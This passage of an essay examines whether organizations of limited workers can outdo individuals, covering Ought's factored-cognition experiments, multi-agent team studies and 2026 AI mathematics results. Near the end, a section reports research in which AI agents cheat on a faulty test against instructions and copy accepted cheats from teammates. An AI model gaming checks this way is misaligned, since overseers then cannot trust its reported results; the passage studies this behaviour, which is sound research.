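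The wheel may be the weaker example. The French students in Derex's experiment made a wheel roll faster without understanding it any better, because they saw its exact speed after each run. One-day workers might manage something similar if they had a slope and a stopwatch. Hessian-free optimization can also be tested, since anyone can time how long a network takes to train. But workers who know only algebra would have to find the method by chance among an enormous number of worse ones.

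How much a group can do depends heavily on how long each worker lasts. Suppose each worker has only one eight-hour day. If the job takes six hours to understand, each worker can contribute two hours, so the group spends three quarters of its time learning the job but still makes progress. If the job takes nine hours to understand and nobody can simplify it, a million workers contribute nothing.

The history of science doesn't show whether a group can develop an idea too complex for any one member to learn in a lifetime. People developed calculus and relativity over many lifetimes, but one person could learn either in a single lifetime. Yudkowsky granted that the difficulty would shrink if the helpers were a civilization of long-lived people like Paul Christiano.

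### Clerks who run a program

One-day workers certainly could do it by carrying out a computation, since any computation breaks down into steps so simple that a clerk can follow them without knowing what they are for. Ought, a nonprofit set up to test ideas like Christiano's, built a question-answering system that demonstrates this. Ought (2018) reports that a person only had to work through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which one can write any program. The system could then reuse those steps to evaluate every other expression automatically.

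A large enough office of clerks could therefore run an AI program much cleverer than any of them, though very slowly. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If all eight billion people each did one calculation a second, without waiting for one another, they would need about a day and a half to do what the chip does in one second.

Yudkowsky called this kind of organization a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for handling Chinese characters, and people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote his replies. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the whole room could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, but the man still couldn't use the room to order the food he likes. Similarly, kind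 and honest clerks couldn't make the program behave well, because they wouldn't know what it was doing.

The clerks show that ordinary minds can match a superior one in principle, but the organization deserves little of the credit, because the understanding is in the program, which somebody had to write. If the clerks have to invent the program themselves, they are in the same position as the workers who know only algebra.

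Christiano accepted much of this. He thought dangerous behavior came from particular kinds of optimization, and he hoped to combine helpers in ways that made them more capable without introducing any of those kinds. He wasn't assuming that a system with good parts must be good, and he agreed that if the helpers ended up running a harmful optimizer, his plan would leave the original problem unsolved.

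As for ability, he expected that even people who each had only a short time to work would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face. He thought he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, or split into parts that people can do separately. He wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment.

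### Ninety seconds each

Ought called the idea "factored cognition" and began testing it on people. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants, many of them from AI research organizations. In all but one session they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one small piece of a problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it further.

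Problems that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the group finished only a few of the questions it attempted. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. Taking ten times as long wouldn't necessarily ruin Christiano's plan, since an AI that had learned to imitate the group wouldn't have to repeat all its work, but it would be a much bigger problem for a company that pays people by the hour.

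In another set of experiments, called Relay, programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler, leaving their notes and code for the next person. They took 281 turns on 40 puzzles and solved four. This result is weaker evidence against relay work than it seems, because each puzzle received about 70 minutes of work on average, and a player working alone might have needed 20 to 90. Some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone.

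The individual chains are more informative. One puzzle went through 41 turns with a mistake in a single line of code, which players had trouble finding in ten minutes. One participant recalled spending entire turns reading the problem and what others had tried, in one case a ten-page document. People made more progress when somebody had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Simon's watchmaker Hora had the same advantage over Tempus, but the Relay players had to work out what the stable units were during their timed turns.

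### Splitting up the checking

Ought then had people split up the work of checking answers instead of the work of answering questions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that answering a question of any interesting complexity had required an extremely large tree of subquestions, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it and offered different answers, one honest and the other meant to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, but the experts gave competing answers to those as well, so each question went to another judge under the same rules. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and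 where it said it.

The trees still became very large. One had no decision after more than two months, 42 smaller questions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but the strategies they found were mostly specific to this game. Ought acknowledged that it hadn't yet shown the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) tried a simpler version using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims backed by quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge rated one step of the argument without seeing the rest, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

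| What the judges had to go on | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% |

With the most detailed arguments, the group rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' ratings after seeing the results. Two other ways of combining the ratings gave accuracies of 59 and 55 percent instead of 69. The difference between 65 and 69 percent is too small to show that longer arguments helped.

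If a group accepts an argument only when every step passes, it will reject more true claims as arguments get longer. If it wrongly rejects a sound step 15 percent of the time, it will accept a true claim with four steps 52 percent of the time, and one with twenty steps only 4 percent of the time. Voting could fix this if the judges' mistakes were independent. If eleven judges voted on each step, and each judge was wrong 15 percent of the time, the group would accept the twenty-step claim about 95 percent of the time.

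But judges seem to have shared some of their mistakes. Under a looser rule for combining ratings, nine false claims got through, and Ought attributed eight of them to judges failing to notice that key evidence was missing.

Sometimes the evidence was in the review but too spread out to quote. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called them "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. He meant that they were immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, partly because one of them had finished college, but no short quotation made it clear. Ought expected that larger trees would help with such cases, and so would letting the second expert object in their own words.

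Ought later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant whose design it describes as an implementation of factored cognition. Ought's earlier experiments with people measured how much is lost by splitting up tasks that one person could do with the whole text and enough time. They didn't test the case Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about, in which nobody in the group can understand the answer. An experiment could get closer to that case by giving several hundred beginners one day each on a subject that takes a week to learn, and asking them to write a correct chapter about it together.

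## Do teams of AI agents meet the same limits?

Ought's volunteers differed in skill and knowledge, which made it hard to tell how much the organization mattered. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and acts step by step, using tools such as a web browser. Researchers can run as many identical copies as they can afford. No copy is more capable than the others, so if a team of them does better than a single agent, the cause must be the way the team is organized or the extra computing power.

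Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also held computing power constant by giving each team the same total number of steps as a single agent, so every team member had fewer. This is the equal-hours standard, which is hard to apply to large human organizations. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure.

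### Five ways to organize the same agents

The simplest arrangement was one agent working alone. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. In "centralized" teams, one agent handed out the work and checked the results. In "decentralized" teams, all the agents debated with one another. "Hybrid" teams had a coordinator but also let the members talk to each other.

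| Task | Worst team compared with one agent | Best team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| System administration and similar work | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis can be divided among several agents. A single agent researching a merger had to search the news, company filings and other sources one after another, and it ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough. A centralized team could research several aspects of the merger at once and raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent.

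The Minecraft tasks were serial. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks onto a grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was useful. The team had to use its limited steps to discuss the work, and the success rate fell from 57 percent with a single agent to 28 percent with the team.

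Independent teams did worst on several tasks, probably because nobody checked their answers. Kim and colleagues report that these teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

### Do better agents need teams less?

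Kim and colleagues found that adding agents usually made results worse when a single agent could already solve more than about 45 percent of a task's problems. Part of the reason is that a better agent has less room to improve. An agent that succeeds 35 percent of the time could nearly triple its score, but one that succeeds 90 percent of the time can improve by at most a ninth. The burden of coordination stays the same, so it is more likely to outweigh the benefit.

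The 45 percent figure is only a rough guide. A single agent succeeded on 63 percent of the office tasks, yet decentralized teams still did slightly better. On web searches a single agent succeeded only 32 percent of the time, but the gain from teamwork was small. With only six kinds of task, it is also hard to separate the effect of the single agent's ability from the effect of how easily the work could be divided. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best team structure for 87 percent of the combinations they had held back to test it.

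The models in this study are more than a year old. Newer models have probably passed the threshold on many of the same tasks, but people will give them harder ones. So a team may still help with a large job that one agent usually fails at, but waste money on a job that one agent can do.

Later work mostly agrees. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a team, at much lower cost. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that built web applications and measured their use of tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose again in larger teams.

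Eight isn't necessarily the best team size, however. Suppose one agent needs 800,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents need 150,000 each. Use per agent falls by more than 80 percent, but the total rises to 1.2 million. Total use also kept rising as teams grew in the study. A company would use the extra tokens only if it wanted the application sooner or the team built a better one.

### Familiar ways to fail

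Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 records of agent teams run on seven popular systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into three groups: problems in the design of the team, such as unclear instructions or roles; agents misunderstanding each other or pursuing conflicting goals; and inadequate checking of the finished work.

Human teams have all these problems. Europa's builders made connecting rings of different diameters, and Thiokol and NASA met many times before the Challenger launch but didn't act on what the engineers knew. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that failures like these may be even more common among AI agents, because they think differently from people. Debate doesn't reliably help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes research in which pressure to agree made agents abandon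 a correct minority view.

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't fix all these failures, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if they are badly structured. This is plausible for unclear roles, since even a brilliant agent can't know that another agent is doing the same job unless it has some way to find out. It is less convincing for careless checking, because a better model might well check properly without any change to the team.

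### Many attempts and a reliable checker

The simplest way to use many agents is to have them all try the same problem. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of including a correct answer, and 1,000 attempts are almost certain to include one. But extra attempts don't help with a problem the model can never solve. If half the problems in a set are unsolvable for the model, the share solved levels off at 50 percent.

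Somebody also has to find the correct answer among the others. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20 percent of the time, a particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If a perfect checker reviews ten attempts, the chance of finding the right answer is 89 percent. If the team instead takes the most common answer, adding attempts lowers the chance of success, because the most common answer is usually the popular wrong one. With 100 attempts, the team gets the right answer only about 8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single attempt.

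Voting works well when the right answer is the most common one. Kim and colleagues cite earlier tests on short programming exercises, in which teams kept improving as they grew and five agents reached 89 percent. On tasks with many steps, though, an early mistake can affect everything that follows, and the agents may understand the situation differently by the time they vote.

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer can verify step by step. An AI can therefore attempt a theorem thousands of times without a mathematician having to read the failures.

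### Teams or single models?

AI systems settled several famous mathematical questions in 2026, though not all by the same method. In May, a general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or built it a system for searching through proof strategies.

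In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents directed by mathematicians showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids can "blow up", or develop a singularity, in a finite time, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI says the work took 88 hours (The New York Times, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). If all the agents worked throughout, they did about 100 years of work in total. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

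This is the best evidence so far that a very large team of agents can solve a very hard problem, but it doesn't show that the team was necessary. The model was new and much stronger than OpenAI's public ones, so a fair test would compare the team with the same model on the same budget, working either alone or in separate attempts that share nothing.

The next results needed far less computing power than the Navier–Stokes proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes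 proof therefore cost at least a thousand times as much as a typical result.

A budget that small rules out a team of 10,000 agents but not a small team. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a prompt that told an OpenAI model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't explained whether the October model wrote each proof in one go or improved it over several rounds. Also, one of the most important October results, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

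The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month is the clearest case of a single model doing the hard part. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle in which a row of switches must be set to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule names positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each additional switch doubles the number. Some methods avoid trying every setting, but since 1999 computer scientists had generally assumed that the time needed would still grow exponentially with the number of switches.

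According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. That is roughly 10 million words, far more than a person could write in a year but only a moderate amount of computing. Anthropic didn't specify whether the model followed one long line of reasoning or made several attempts, but either way the result doesn't look like the work of a huge organization. The model still depended on accumulated human knowledge, and the paper cites 92 earlier works.

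| Result in 2026 | How AI produced it |
|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | A general-purpose model with no special system for searching for proofs |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September | About 10,000 agents, for millions of dollars |
| 372 open problems, October | About three hours of computing per result, on average |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic's proof), October | One model, with 14 million tokens of output |

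These cases suggest that most of the progress came from better individual models, and that large teams helped with at least some of the hardest problems. They aren't a controlled experiment, and the companies chose which successes to publish. But if organizing more agents were enough, the companies could have gotten the same results years earlier with large teams of weaker models.

The two separate efforts also duplicated some work. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time. In November, both companies proved on the same day that VP and VNP are different, an algebraic version of the claim that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that the two proofs give slightly different bounds, and that Anthropic's is stronger. A second proof is a useful check, but the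 second company might have discovered more by working on something else.

### The readers can't keep up

A computer can check a proof much faster than people can understand it. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and publish its refutation. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo describes the first version as completely unreadable. The group rewrote it before publication and planned a further version that people could follow in full. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

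The problem was even larger in November, when Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 20 months to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

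Lean greatly weakens the recognition limit for mathematics but doesn't remove it. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed this for the October results that came with complete Lean proofs. Choosing which of several hundred new theorems deserve further work also takes judgment that Lean can't provide.

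### Cheating that spreads

A team can also learn the wrong behavior from a checker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one test for each program was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

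Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Among agents who could see a record of their teammates' work, 94 percent cheated when the record contained a cheat labeled as accepted, and 4 percent cheated when it contained only honest work. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the record seemed to permit cheating.

Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. The cheat may have served as a demonstration as well as a permission, since it gave agents an example of code that passed when honest code always failed.

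Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share in that later round was 12 percent. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of agents without one.

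Larger teams are more likely to include an agent that cheats. If each agent has a 7 percent chance of cheating, independently of the others, a team of 16 has about a 69 percent chance of including at least one cheater. If the system accepts the cheater's result and the other agents can see it, cheating can spread through the team. NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings over several years, but these agents changed their behavior within a few rounds.

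The results don't show that every team of agents will do this. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other research that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the outcome may depend on the model and the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that honest code couldn't pass. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

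### Could a company made of copies escape?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people pay too much attention to how smart individual AI models will be and not enough to what large numbers of them could do together. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. Because these workers would be software, the company could copy them, combine what they had learned and improve them far faster than any firm can train people. Patel later made an animated version of the essay, *What will automated firms look like?*

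Copying AI agents would remove some of the most serious limits on human organizations. A company that had trained one excellent chip designer could have a thousand the same day. Brooks's four new programmers wouldn't need a month of teaching, because they could start as copies of someone who already knew the system. The plant that made Fogbank could have kept a copy of every experienced worker, including what they knew but had never written down. Copies, like the members of Bostrom's copy clan, would also have less reason to hide bad news from each other.

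Sharing what each copy learns is harder. Distillation trains one model on another's output, and merging combines several trained models into one, so in principle a thousand copies could do different jobs and then share what they learned. Written notes may carry much less. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. Losing most of the tendency to cheat was fortunate, but useful habits might get lost in the same way.

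A company of AI copies would still have to wait for steps that must be done in order. A thousand copies of a designer can't think through one long argument a thousand times as fast as one copy can. The Minecraft teams met the same limit on a smaller scale. Faster computers would help, but they would help a single agent just as much.

The copies would also tend to have the same ideas. If the quality of their ideas were correlated at 0.9, the best idea from a thousand copies would be about as good as the best from four independent thinkers.

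Finally, the company would need to know which copies were doing well before it could copy, merge or evolve them. That is easy if they are proving theorems in Lean. But if they are choosing a strategy for the next ten years, a manager who is also a copy may approve a bad plan for the same reasons that another copy proposed it, and the company may have to wait most of the ten years to learn that the plan was bad.
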